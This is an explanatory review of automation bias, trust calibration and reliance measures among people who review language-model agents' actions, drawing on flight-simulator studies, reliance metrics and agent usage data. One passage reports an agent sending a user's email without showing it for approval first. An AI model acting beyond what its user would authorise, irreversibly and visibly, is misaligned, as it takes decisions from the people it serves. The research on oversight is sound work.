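# Automation bias and trust calibration in people who review the actions of language-model agents

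## What people do when they review an agent's actions

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. Early studies, in the 1990s, dealt mostly with pilots, and later ones with radiologists and other clinicians. The bias now matters for language-model agents, in which a language model (a program that produces text) chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as sending mail or running commands. Agents make mistakes, so their designers usually build in review steps where a person can accept, refuse or change what the agent has done or proposes to do.

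The value of a review step depends on how well people review. People approve wrong output, and they also reject sound output, which means losing the help they wanted from the agent. This is why researchers are interested in trust calibration, the match between a person's trust and the agent's actual reliability.

### Four review tasks

For example, an assistant might have access to a user's mailbox, travel account and files. The user writes a short email to a client, declining to bring a deadline forward, and the assistant offers a rewrite that is more polite and easier to follow. The user then has to choose between the two drafts and check whether the rewrite still declines.

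Next, the user asks the assistant to move a trip from Tuesday to Thursday. The assistant responds with a plan to cancel the flight, book a later one, move the hotel booking and tell the colleague at the destination. To approve a plan, the user has to judge the steps before they are taken, when nobody knows their results. The user also has to consider anything the plan leaves out, such as the hotel's fee for late changes.

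Then the assistant asks to delete 140 old files to free storage. This is an approval prompt, a request to allow one specific action before the agent carries it out. The question is narrow, and the reviewer can answer it with a click. But the deletion may be hard to undo, and the reviewer may not notice from a list of 140 file names that one of the files is a signed contract.

In the evening the assistant reports what it did, and the user checks the finished work. By then, refusing an action can't prevent it and can only start a repair.

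### Following wrong output, and missing what the system did not flag

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong output, as when a user sends an email that an agent rewrote even though the rewrite changed "no" to "we will try". In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an agent's plan leaves out a hotel fee that is listed in the booking confirmation, and the user doesn't check the confirmation.

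People also miss problems when they work without automation, so a missed problem is weak evidence about automation's effect unless we know how often people miss the same problem unaided. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, made that comparison in a flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, fully describes what appears to be the same experiment, since the numbers match.

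Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events in all. Half the students had only these instruments, while the other half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could miss events or give faulty advice, and that the instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no message for six events, and its recommendation contradicted the instruments for six others.

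Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. The scoring was lenient, because any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%. Only one student followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. This last result has no control group because students without the aid received no directives, so it shows how common the error was but not how much the aid added to it.

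The aid still helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about eleven more events right where the aid was correct and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong. If those rates held, the gains and losses would cancel out when the aid failed on roughly one event in five. The rates would probably change, though, because people would presumably notice a much worse aid. The simulator also counted every event equally, whereas an agent that deletes a contract does more harm than one that writes a clumsy greeting.

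The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so believing it too much does not seem to explain their errors. The aid announced 94% of events, but students put the figure at about 81% on average. They also underestimated how often its directives were correct. Knowing that the aid was fallible, and even overestimating how fallible it was, did not make them check it. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong directives.

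Several obvious remedies also had little effect. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka added a second crew member for some participants, showed others the word "Verify" with every directive, and varied the training. Neither the second person nor the prompt measurably changed either type of error. Training that explained commission and omission errors reduced the number of wrong directives people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but omission errors did not change. Training that only told people they must verify had no significant effect.

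Results from pilots matter here because students flying for course credit are not professionals with something at stake. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false message that an engine was on fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though they had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. They then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an earlier simulation in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine. About 75% complied, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

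People still show automation bias with systems newer than the cockpit computers of the 1990s. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A figure like 65% is therefore a poor guess for any particular agent.

### Complacency and disuse

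Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because a person expects it to work. It differs from automation bias in that it concerns people's attention rather than their decisions. A user who answers email while an assistant rebooks a trip, and never checks the bookings, is complacent even if the bookings are correct. If the assistant books the wrong day and the user misses it, the inattention has caused an omission error.

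Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, linked complacency and automation bias through attention. Their review of the experiments found that complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the flight simulator, the target drifts away if people neglect the joystick for a few seconds, but usually nothing happens if they neglect a gauge that the aid is already monitoring, so they attend to the joystick. When the aid does fail, they have stopped looking at the reading that would reveal the failure.

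Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review that found automation bias in single tasks as well, such as reading scans for cancer. They separate a weak form, in which people follow the system without consulting contradicting evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which people know of the evidence and follow the system regardless. (There is an awkward case in between, where someone looks straight at the contradicting reading and does not take it in.)

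The distinction matters when designing a review step. Displaying the hotel's fee next to the plan would help a user who had not looked for it, but would do much less for a user who saw the fee and assumed the assistant must have dealt with it. Which kind of user is more common may depend on how hard the evidence is to get. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Skitka's group in which belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when all the contradicting data were in plain view, but vigilance and effort mattered more than belief when the data took work to find.

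People also make the opposite mistake of neglecting or underusing automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call this "disuse" and call over-reliance "misuse". They attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the real problem is. Suppose an assistant warns the user about any deletion that might remove a file they need, and 10 out of 1,000 deletions really would. The warning appears on 9 of those 10 and, by mistake, on 5% of the rest, which is about 50. The user then sees about 59 warnings, of which about 50 are false, and learns to click past them, even though the detector sounds quite accurate.

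Disuse can also occur after people watch an algorithm err. Researchers who study "algorithm aversion" have documented this even where the algorithm demonstrably outperformed human judgment. A user who caught the assistant softening one email might refuse all later rewrites, including better ones. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use* that operators often underuse aids as well as over-rely on them, so a remedy that simply makes people more suspicious may replace over-reliance with underuse.

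### What changes when the system acts

The monitoring aid in the simulator could only advise, and a student still had to press the button. An agent with permission to act can cancel a user's flight itself, and if the user does not object in time, the cancellation stands as if they had approved it. An omission error in the simulator left a gauge unattended for ten seconds, but with an agent it leaves a wrong action in place.

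Agents also work through many steps, and mistakes carry forward. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that a wrong judgment by an agent can become embedded in a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning. If each step independently has a 98% chance of being correct, and no mistakes are fixed along the way, a twenty-step task has about a two-in-three chance of containing no mistakes. Real steps are not independent, and this can make review harder. If the assistant picks the wrong Thursday at the start, the flight, the hotel and the message to the colleague will all have the same wrong date, so a user who checks them against each other won't find the mistake.

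The largest difference is probably that the students had gauges they knew were always right. People who review agents often have no such independent instrument, or have to find one.

| Review task | In the running example | Evidence that does not come from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between drafts | The rewritten email | The user's own draft, and what the user meant to say |
| Approving a plan | The trip change | The airline's and hotel's terms, if the user opens them |
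| Approving a single action | Deleting old files | The files, if the user opens the folder |
| Checking finished work | The evening report | The sent mail, the bookings and the folder as they now stand |

The gap affects what counts as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that the term applies only where contradicting evidence was available, so a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction may be showing bias only if the instruments disagree with it. They would also exclude errors by people with an unreasonable workload. By that standard, a user who approves the deletion from a list of file names, with no way to open the files, is not showing automation bias. Urging the user to be more careful would not help, because the designer left them no choice but to guess.

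The standard is hard to apply in borderline cases, however, because evidence about an agent's actions nearly always exists somewhere. For example, it is unclear whether a cancellation fee on page four of a hotel's terms counts as "available". There is no agreed point at which evidence is so hard to find that a reviewer is not at fault for failing to check it.

Frequent approval does not prove automation bias, because most of the actions may be sound. If an agent proposes 100 actions and 95 are sound, a reviewer who rejects only the five bad ones has the same 95% approval rate as one who rejects five sound ones and approves every bad one. High approval rates for deployed agents could therefore come from either kind of reviewer.

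In the simulator, a student who always followed the aid would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, compared with the 83.68 that students managed without it. Following the aid was therefore a reasonable policy overall. Students who had both the aid and perfect instruments scored 88.67, so their own checking added less than one correct response per hundred events to what they would have scored by always following the aid.

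## How trust is matched to reliability, and how the match is measured

Always following an aid can be appropriate given its average reliability, but it still lets all of the aid's mistakes through. Researchers therefore distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's expectation that an agent will do what the person wants in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the agent's output or action.

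People can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude that is shaped by beliefs and in turn shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A user may trust an assistant to rebook a trip but still do it by hand, because explaining which seat to book would take longer. Another user may distrust the assistant but approve its plan because there is no time to read it.

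Questionnaires about trust are a poor guide to reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration, the match between trust and reliability, can fail in two directions. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". In their example of overtrust, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of distrust, they describe how some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of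 the controllers' benefit.

Resolution is how finely a user's trust distinguishes better performance from worse. If an assistant gets 99% of hotel bookings right but only 70% of visa questions, a user who trusts it 90% on bookings and 88% on visa questions has poor resolution. For a single approval, the useful kind of resolution is how well trust separates cases where the agent is right from cases where it is wrong.

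Lee and See add specificity, which comes in two forms. A user with high functional specificity decides separately how much to trust the assistant's rewriting and its bookings. High temporal specificity means trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the assistant's reliability. If the airline's website is down and the assistant is working from yesterday's timetable, the user should trust its flight times less today, even if they were accurate last month.

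### Why a calibrated reviewer can miss every error

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 5 are wrong. Reviewer A trusts every action 95% and accepts them all. Reviewer B refuses 4 of the 5 wrong actions and also refuses 5 of the 95 sound ones. Two measures describe their mistakes:

- over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- under-reliance = sound outputs refused ÷ all sound outputs

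| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions accepted, out of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Sound actions refused, out of 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | about 5% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 95 | 94 |

Reviewer A's average trust matches the agent's reliability exactly, but A catches no unsound actions. Reviewer B accepts 91 of the 100 actions, of which 90 (99%) are sound, and refuses 9, of which 5 (56%) are sound. If B's trust in each group equals the percentage of sound actions in it, B's trust also averages 95% over the 100 actions. A and B are then equally well calibrated, but B is far more useful because B's trust has resolution, meaning that it is higher for the group in which more of the actions are sound.

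Counting correct decisions makes the comparison worse, since it puts A ahead of B by 95 to 94. Any score that weighs all decisions equally will be too high for a reviewer who approves everything without looking, as long as the agent is usually right. B is the better reviewer only if accepting a wrong action does more harm than refusing a sound one. The difference need not be large. B prevents four wrong actions but refuses five sound ones, so B is better if a wrong action does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

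### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A reviewer can reduce over-reliance just by refusing more actions, both sound and wrong. Signal detection theory separates this strictness from the ability to tell wrong actions from sound ones. It uses the hit rate, H, which is the share of wrong actions the reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of sound actions the reviewer refuses. H is therefore 100% minus over-reliance, and F equals under-reliance.

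The theory assumes that each action arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion follows a bell curve for sound actions and another bell curve, shifted upward, for wrong ones. The reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. In the usual version, where both curves have the same spread, the formulas are:

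- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at 0. For reviewer B, H is 4/5, or 80%, and F is 5/95, or 5.3%, which gives z-values of 0.84 and −1.62. So d′ is 0.84 + 1.62, or about 2.5, and c is about 0.39. A reviewer who refused at random would have a d′ of 0. The positive c means that B tends to accept unless fairly suspicious.

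A warning to be more careful might change only B's threshold, c. Suppose B's sensitivity, d′, stays the same and B lowers the threshold until B refuses 95% of wrong actions. The false-alarm rate, F, then rises to about 21%, so B refuses about 20 of the 95 sound actions instead of 5. To catch more errors without refusing more sound actions, B needs a higher d′, which usually means better evidence or more time.

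The right threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. A wrong action is about 2.6 times as likely as a sound one to arouse the level of suspicion at B's threshold. But sound actions are 19 times as common, so an action right at the threshold is still about seven times more likely to be sound than wrong. Refusing it makes sense if a wrong action does at least seven times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is probably true of deleting a signed contract, but probably not of an awkward phrase in an email. A reviewer who uses one threshold for everything will be too lenient with deletions or too strict about phrasing.

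These measures need many wrong actions, and reliable agents produce few. If B had caught three of the five errors instead of four, d′ would have dropped from 2.5 to 1.9. Reviewer A's d′ is undefined, because z of 0% is minus infinity. Researchers often add half a case to each count and one to each total to avoid this problem, but here that would give A a d′ of about 1.2, even though A never refused anything. The correction distorts the result because there are 95 sound actions and only 5 wrong ones. Measuring reviewers of a good agent therefore requires collecting thousands of real actions or planting errors.

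Even an ideal reviewer cannot catch errors that the available information does not reveal. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation. It also separates the loss caused by following recommendations too often or too seldom from the loss caused by failing to distinguish those that should be followed from those that shouldn't. A rational decision-maker who sees only a list of 140 file names may do no better than the user.

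### Measures that start from the person's own answer

Over-reliance and under-reliance do not reveal whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may have held the same wrong view already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that take the person's first answer into account:

- relative AI reliance = cases where the person starts wrong, the AI is right and the person ends right ÷ all cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right
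- relative self-reliance = cases where the person starts right, the AI is wrong and the person ends right ÷ all cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong

Suppose a user sorts 100 old files into "keep" and "delete" before seeing the assistant's list. The user and the assistant are both right about 75 files and both wrong about 5. Only the assistant is right about another 15, and only the user is right about the last 5. After seeing the list, the user switches to the assistant's answer on 12 of the 15 and keeps the right answer on 2 of the 5. Relative AI reliance is 12/15, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 2/5, or 40%.

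The user's final answers matched the assistant's on 8 of the 10 files where the assistant was wrong, which gives an over-reliance of 80%. But on 5 of those 8 files the user had made the same mistake independently, so the assistant misled the user on only 3. A designer who saw only the 80% might blame the assistant's influence, when most of the problem was that the user did not know which files mattered.

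A drawback of these measures is that people must answer first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them had people decide in sequential steps. People rarely use agents this way. A user who asks an assistant to rebook a trip hasn't already planned an itinerary, and having to plan one would defeat the purpose of asking. It would also make the user think about the task in a way that might change how much they rely on the assistant.

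Measures like these can show whether a remedy improves discernment or only makes people more accepting. Explanations often only make people more accepting. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the advice. But relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation, so people accepted more of both the good and the bad advice. These ranges are too wide to tell whether the tradeoff is trivial or severe.

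*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding plain-language explanations improved appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. If explanations make people accept all advice slightly more readily, overall appropriate reliance will rise whenever most of the advice is correct.

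### How trust forms

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these is more fragile. If an assistant books five trips correctly and gets the sixth wrong, a user who knows only this record has little basis for guessing which bookings to check. They could guess better if they also knew that the assistant reads fares from a cached page.

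It takes people a long time to learn from experience whether an agent is good or excellent. An agent that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, has a 36% chance of completing 20 actions without a mistake. If it does, its user cannot distinguish it from an agent that is right 99.9% of the time. An agent that is right only 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of such a run, so users can identify bad agents fairly quickly. But people may not act on what they have seen. In one experiment on the effort of checking, an AI's early accuracy did not change how much people checked later.

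Reviewers also learn little from experience without feedback. If the assistant deletes a contract in March and the user doesn't look for it until November, the deletion seems like a success until then. If reviewer A finds out about only one of the five wrong actions, the agent will seem 99% reliable to A. When B refuses a sound action, the agent never carries it out, so B may never learn that the refusal was needless. Users can therefore stay overconfident about the actions they accepted and too suspicious of the ones they refused.

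Where people lack feedback, they have to judge from how the output reads. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct, and compared their estimates with the probability the model internally assigned to each answer. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations so that the expressed uncertainty matched the internal probability, people's calibration and resolution both improved.

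So some of the information that reviewers need already exists inside the model, and the wording of its answers can convey or hide it. But the participants were judging answers to questions, and it is less clear what the corresponding probability would be for an eight-step trip change, where the model might be nearly certain of each step and wrong about what the user wanted.

Stakes matter too, but perhaps less than how hard an action is to undo. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can send messages and change files. All had used chatbots, but they had little experience delegating to an agent. Each student completed five tasks in the same order and rated the agent after each one on scales from 1 to 5.

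| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in files | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, the agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for review. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only identified a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone do not have this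 effect. They call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even when the work was good.

The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others, so students may have trusted the agent less there partly because it did worse. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email and submission tasks differ in several ways at once, and that the fixed order could have affected the ratings. They also say the students "calibrated" their trust by task, but the evidence shows only functional specificity, meaning that students gave the same agent different trust ratings for different work. Showing calibration would require comparing those ratings with how often the agent was right at each task.

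Trust returned to 3.95 on the next task, so the students' discomfort about the email did not spread to everything the agent did. This is roughly what Lee and See would want from a user, and it suggests that a single question about how much someone trusts "the agent" will miss important differences in trust between tasks.

### Whether experienced users are better calibrated

Twenty students in 45-minute sessions cannot show how trust develops over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers usage data on a much larger scale. Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude language models, and at the time of the study its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before each action by default. Users could switch this off and let the agent run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to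 over 40%. Over a similar range, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to interrupting it in around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a change in how they supervise. On this view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise would then suggest that people who stop approving each action are still paying attention.

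A shift toward auto-approval could produce these figures even if users' judgment did not improve. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% of turns in other sessions. If the share of auto-approved sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. A gap as wide as 21% to 1% would be surprising, but some gap is likely, because users who are asked about each action can object at the prompt instead of interrupting. The published curves combine both kinds of session, so they don't show how much of the rise comes from a change in the share of auto-approved sessions.

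Anthropic names other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default setting at the time also pushed newcomers toward approving each step, and some may have taken a while to change it. The heaviest users may also differ from everyone else. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five sessions a day. People who found the agent unreliable are less likely to have stayed that long.

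Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Counting every interruption as a caught error would therefore overstate how many errors users catch.

Some of the data fit better calibration, since people intervened less as the agent improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the agent could also have caused the fall directly, by asking for less help or making fewer visible mistakes.

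Data from Anthropic's public interface, which other developers use to build their own agents, are harder to reconcile with calibration. People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks fail more often, people are less involved where errors are more likely. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. This is plausible, but it would mean that practicality determines the level of oversight.

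A later report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), offers some evidence that certain people can safely delegate more. A language model read the transcript of each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated the user's expertise at the task. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Experts also delegated more work per instruction, with each instruction leading to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices.

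However, that expertise is knowledge of the subject, not time spent with the agent, so an accountant on their first day with Claude Code could count as an expert at reconciling accounts. The ratings are also partly circular, because one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent, and correcting it probably helps a session succeed.

The usage data show that experienced users supervise differently, but not whether they judge better. The data can't be used to measure over-reliance, because that requires knowing which accepted actions were wrong. A direct test would plant commands known to be dangerous and count how many of those commands users let through.

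### Distrust after errors

Experience can also push trust too low. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran experiments in which people chose whether a statistical model or a human would make forecasts that determined their pay. One task was to use application data to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. This lowered their pay, because accurate forecasts earned more.

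Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found a seemingly opposite effect in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people to estimate quantities such as a song's future chart position or the weight of a stranger in a photograph, and gave them numerical advice. People moved their estimates further toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

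The two findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail. People seem to start out willing to follow algorithms, then rely on them much less after seeing them make mistakes. They also judge an algorithm more harshly when the alternative is their own judgment than when it is a stranger's. Raees and Papangelis likewise list confidence in one's own ability among the reasons people refuse advice. This suggests that an agent's user may go from too much trust to too little, without a long period in between when trust matches the agent's reliability.

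Losing trust after an error is often reasonable, but the loss may spread too far. If the assistant softens a refusal in one email, that is good evidence about how well it rewrites text, some evidence about how well it follows instructions, and hardly any about whether it can read a timetable. If the user also stops using it for trips, their trust has low functional specificity. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments used only one kind of task, so participants could not have limited their distrust to some tasks.

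People who are inclined to trust may be better monitors than one would expect. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. The system's reliability was constant. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people adjust more readily to the system's actual capability. If that is right, choosing suspicious people as reviewers could result in fewer failures being caught.

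### Whether people and AI do better together

If people knew when to rely on an AI system and when to overrule it, the two together should outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, tested this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. They compared each combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever performed better. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than that benchmark, but better than humans alone.

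Both results can hold at once, as the file-sorting example shows. The user alone was right about 80 files and the assistant alone about 90. With the assistant's help, the user got 89 right, 9 more than alone, but the user's review left the list one file worse than the assistant's own. The 89 were 75 that both had right from the start, 12 where the user switched to the assistant's correct answer, and 2 where the user rightly kept their own answer.

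In a choice between two options, the combination of person and AI beats the AI alone only if the person overturns more of the AI's wrong answers than its right ones. The user in the example overturned 2 wrong answers and 3 right ones, and Reviewer B stopped 4 wrong actions and 5 sound ones, so neither met this condition. As the AI gets better, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn, so a reviewer needs better resolution to avoid lowering accuracy. This fits another of Vaccaro and colleagues' findings, that combinations tended to gain when the human was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better.

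The experiments also showed losses in tasks where people made decisions and more promising results in tasks where people created something, such as text, though far fewer experiments involved creating things. Agents do both kinds of task, so the average may not apply to any particular use. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of them tested systems that gave advice but could not act on it.

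More recent reviews have not produced a better average, partly because researchers measure different things. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often confuse how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are, even though the effect of more reliance depends on which recommendations people accept. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, an intervention such as an explanation improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six. The participants in 20 of the 22 were novices, who may be the people least able to tell when an AI is wrong.

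The benchmark can also mislead when applied to agents, because it usually counts all errors equally. Refusing a sound flight change makes the user ask again, while approving a wrong one may cost the user the fare. When all errors count equally, reviewer B makes the agent slightly worse, with 94 correct outcomes instead of 95. If each wrong action counts as 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the agent alone causes 100 units of harm and the agent with B causes 25.

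## Why people choose an agent's draft over their own

A user who rejects an agent's rewrite of an email can fall back on their own draft, whereas one who refuses a flight change or a file deletion usually has nothing to put in its place. The user also knows better than anyone what the email was meant to say. Yet people in a large British experiment mostly preferred the AI's wording to their own, even for text that stated their own opinions.

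### Opinion paragraphs with and without AI

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,501 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Each participant wrote about three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A language model (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) wrote its own version from either the rating, the reasons or the whole paragraph. The participant edited the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

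Writers preferred the AI's version in 63.0% of the 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the remaining 21%. They edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that AI might be involved. The main comparison left out cases where the writer had preferred their own paragraph, so it covers text people might really have sent. Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers how acceptable they would find each kind of change, on a scale where 50 is neutral.

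| How the writing or writer seemed with AI | Change in readers' ratings (0–100 scale) | Writers' acceptance of such a change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also thought the writers of the AI versions were more confident, more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer. Writers liked the idea of seeming clearer, but generally didn't want AI to change how their political opinions, emotions or background came across.

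Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that the AI versions made those impressions less accurate. Yet many writers said the AI's version reflected their opinion better. Both could be true, since a paragraph can include a reason the writer forgot to mention and still make the writer sound too sure of it.

The changes were smaller when the model had more to work with. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model saw only the agreement rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. An assistant that rewrites a user's finished email therefore still alters the impression, but probably less than one that writes from the instruction "tell them no".

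### Why warnings did not help

Writers may have accepted these changes because they did not know about them. To test this, Röttger and colleagues gave 669 new writers the same task. About three-quarters of them had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose a version. Different groups were warned about changes that writers tend to dislike, such as seeming more extreme, changes they tend to like, such as seeming clearer, or both. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure.

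Röttger and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. Someone who knows that AI tends to exaggerate opinions still has to work out whether a particular paragraph exaggerates theirs, and a shift of four or five points may be hard for them to notice. The warning is much like the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulator, which prompted people to check without showing them where to look. Each warning also went to fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

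The experiment shows that a general notice, like those many AI products already display, is not enough to make people edit. A warning that marked the sentence where the AI had strengthened a claim might work better.

### Better writing, or writing that reads well

The simplest explanation for the preference is that the AI wrote better paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues found that readers who didn't know the source also preferred the AI versions on clarity, relevance and information. In one follow-up, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to give a paragraph's author, knowing that the sum would triple and that the author could return some of it. They gave 1.56p more when the author had used AI. In another follow-up, with 7,996 readers, the AI versions moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Writers who wanted to be trusted or to persuade therefore had good reason to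 choose the AI's version.

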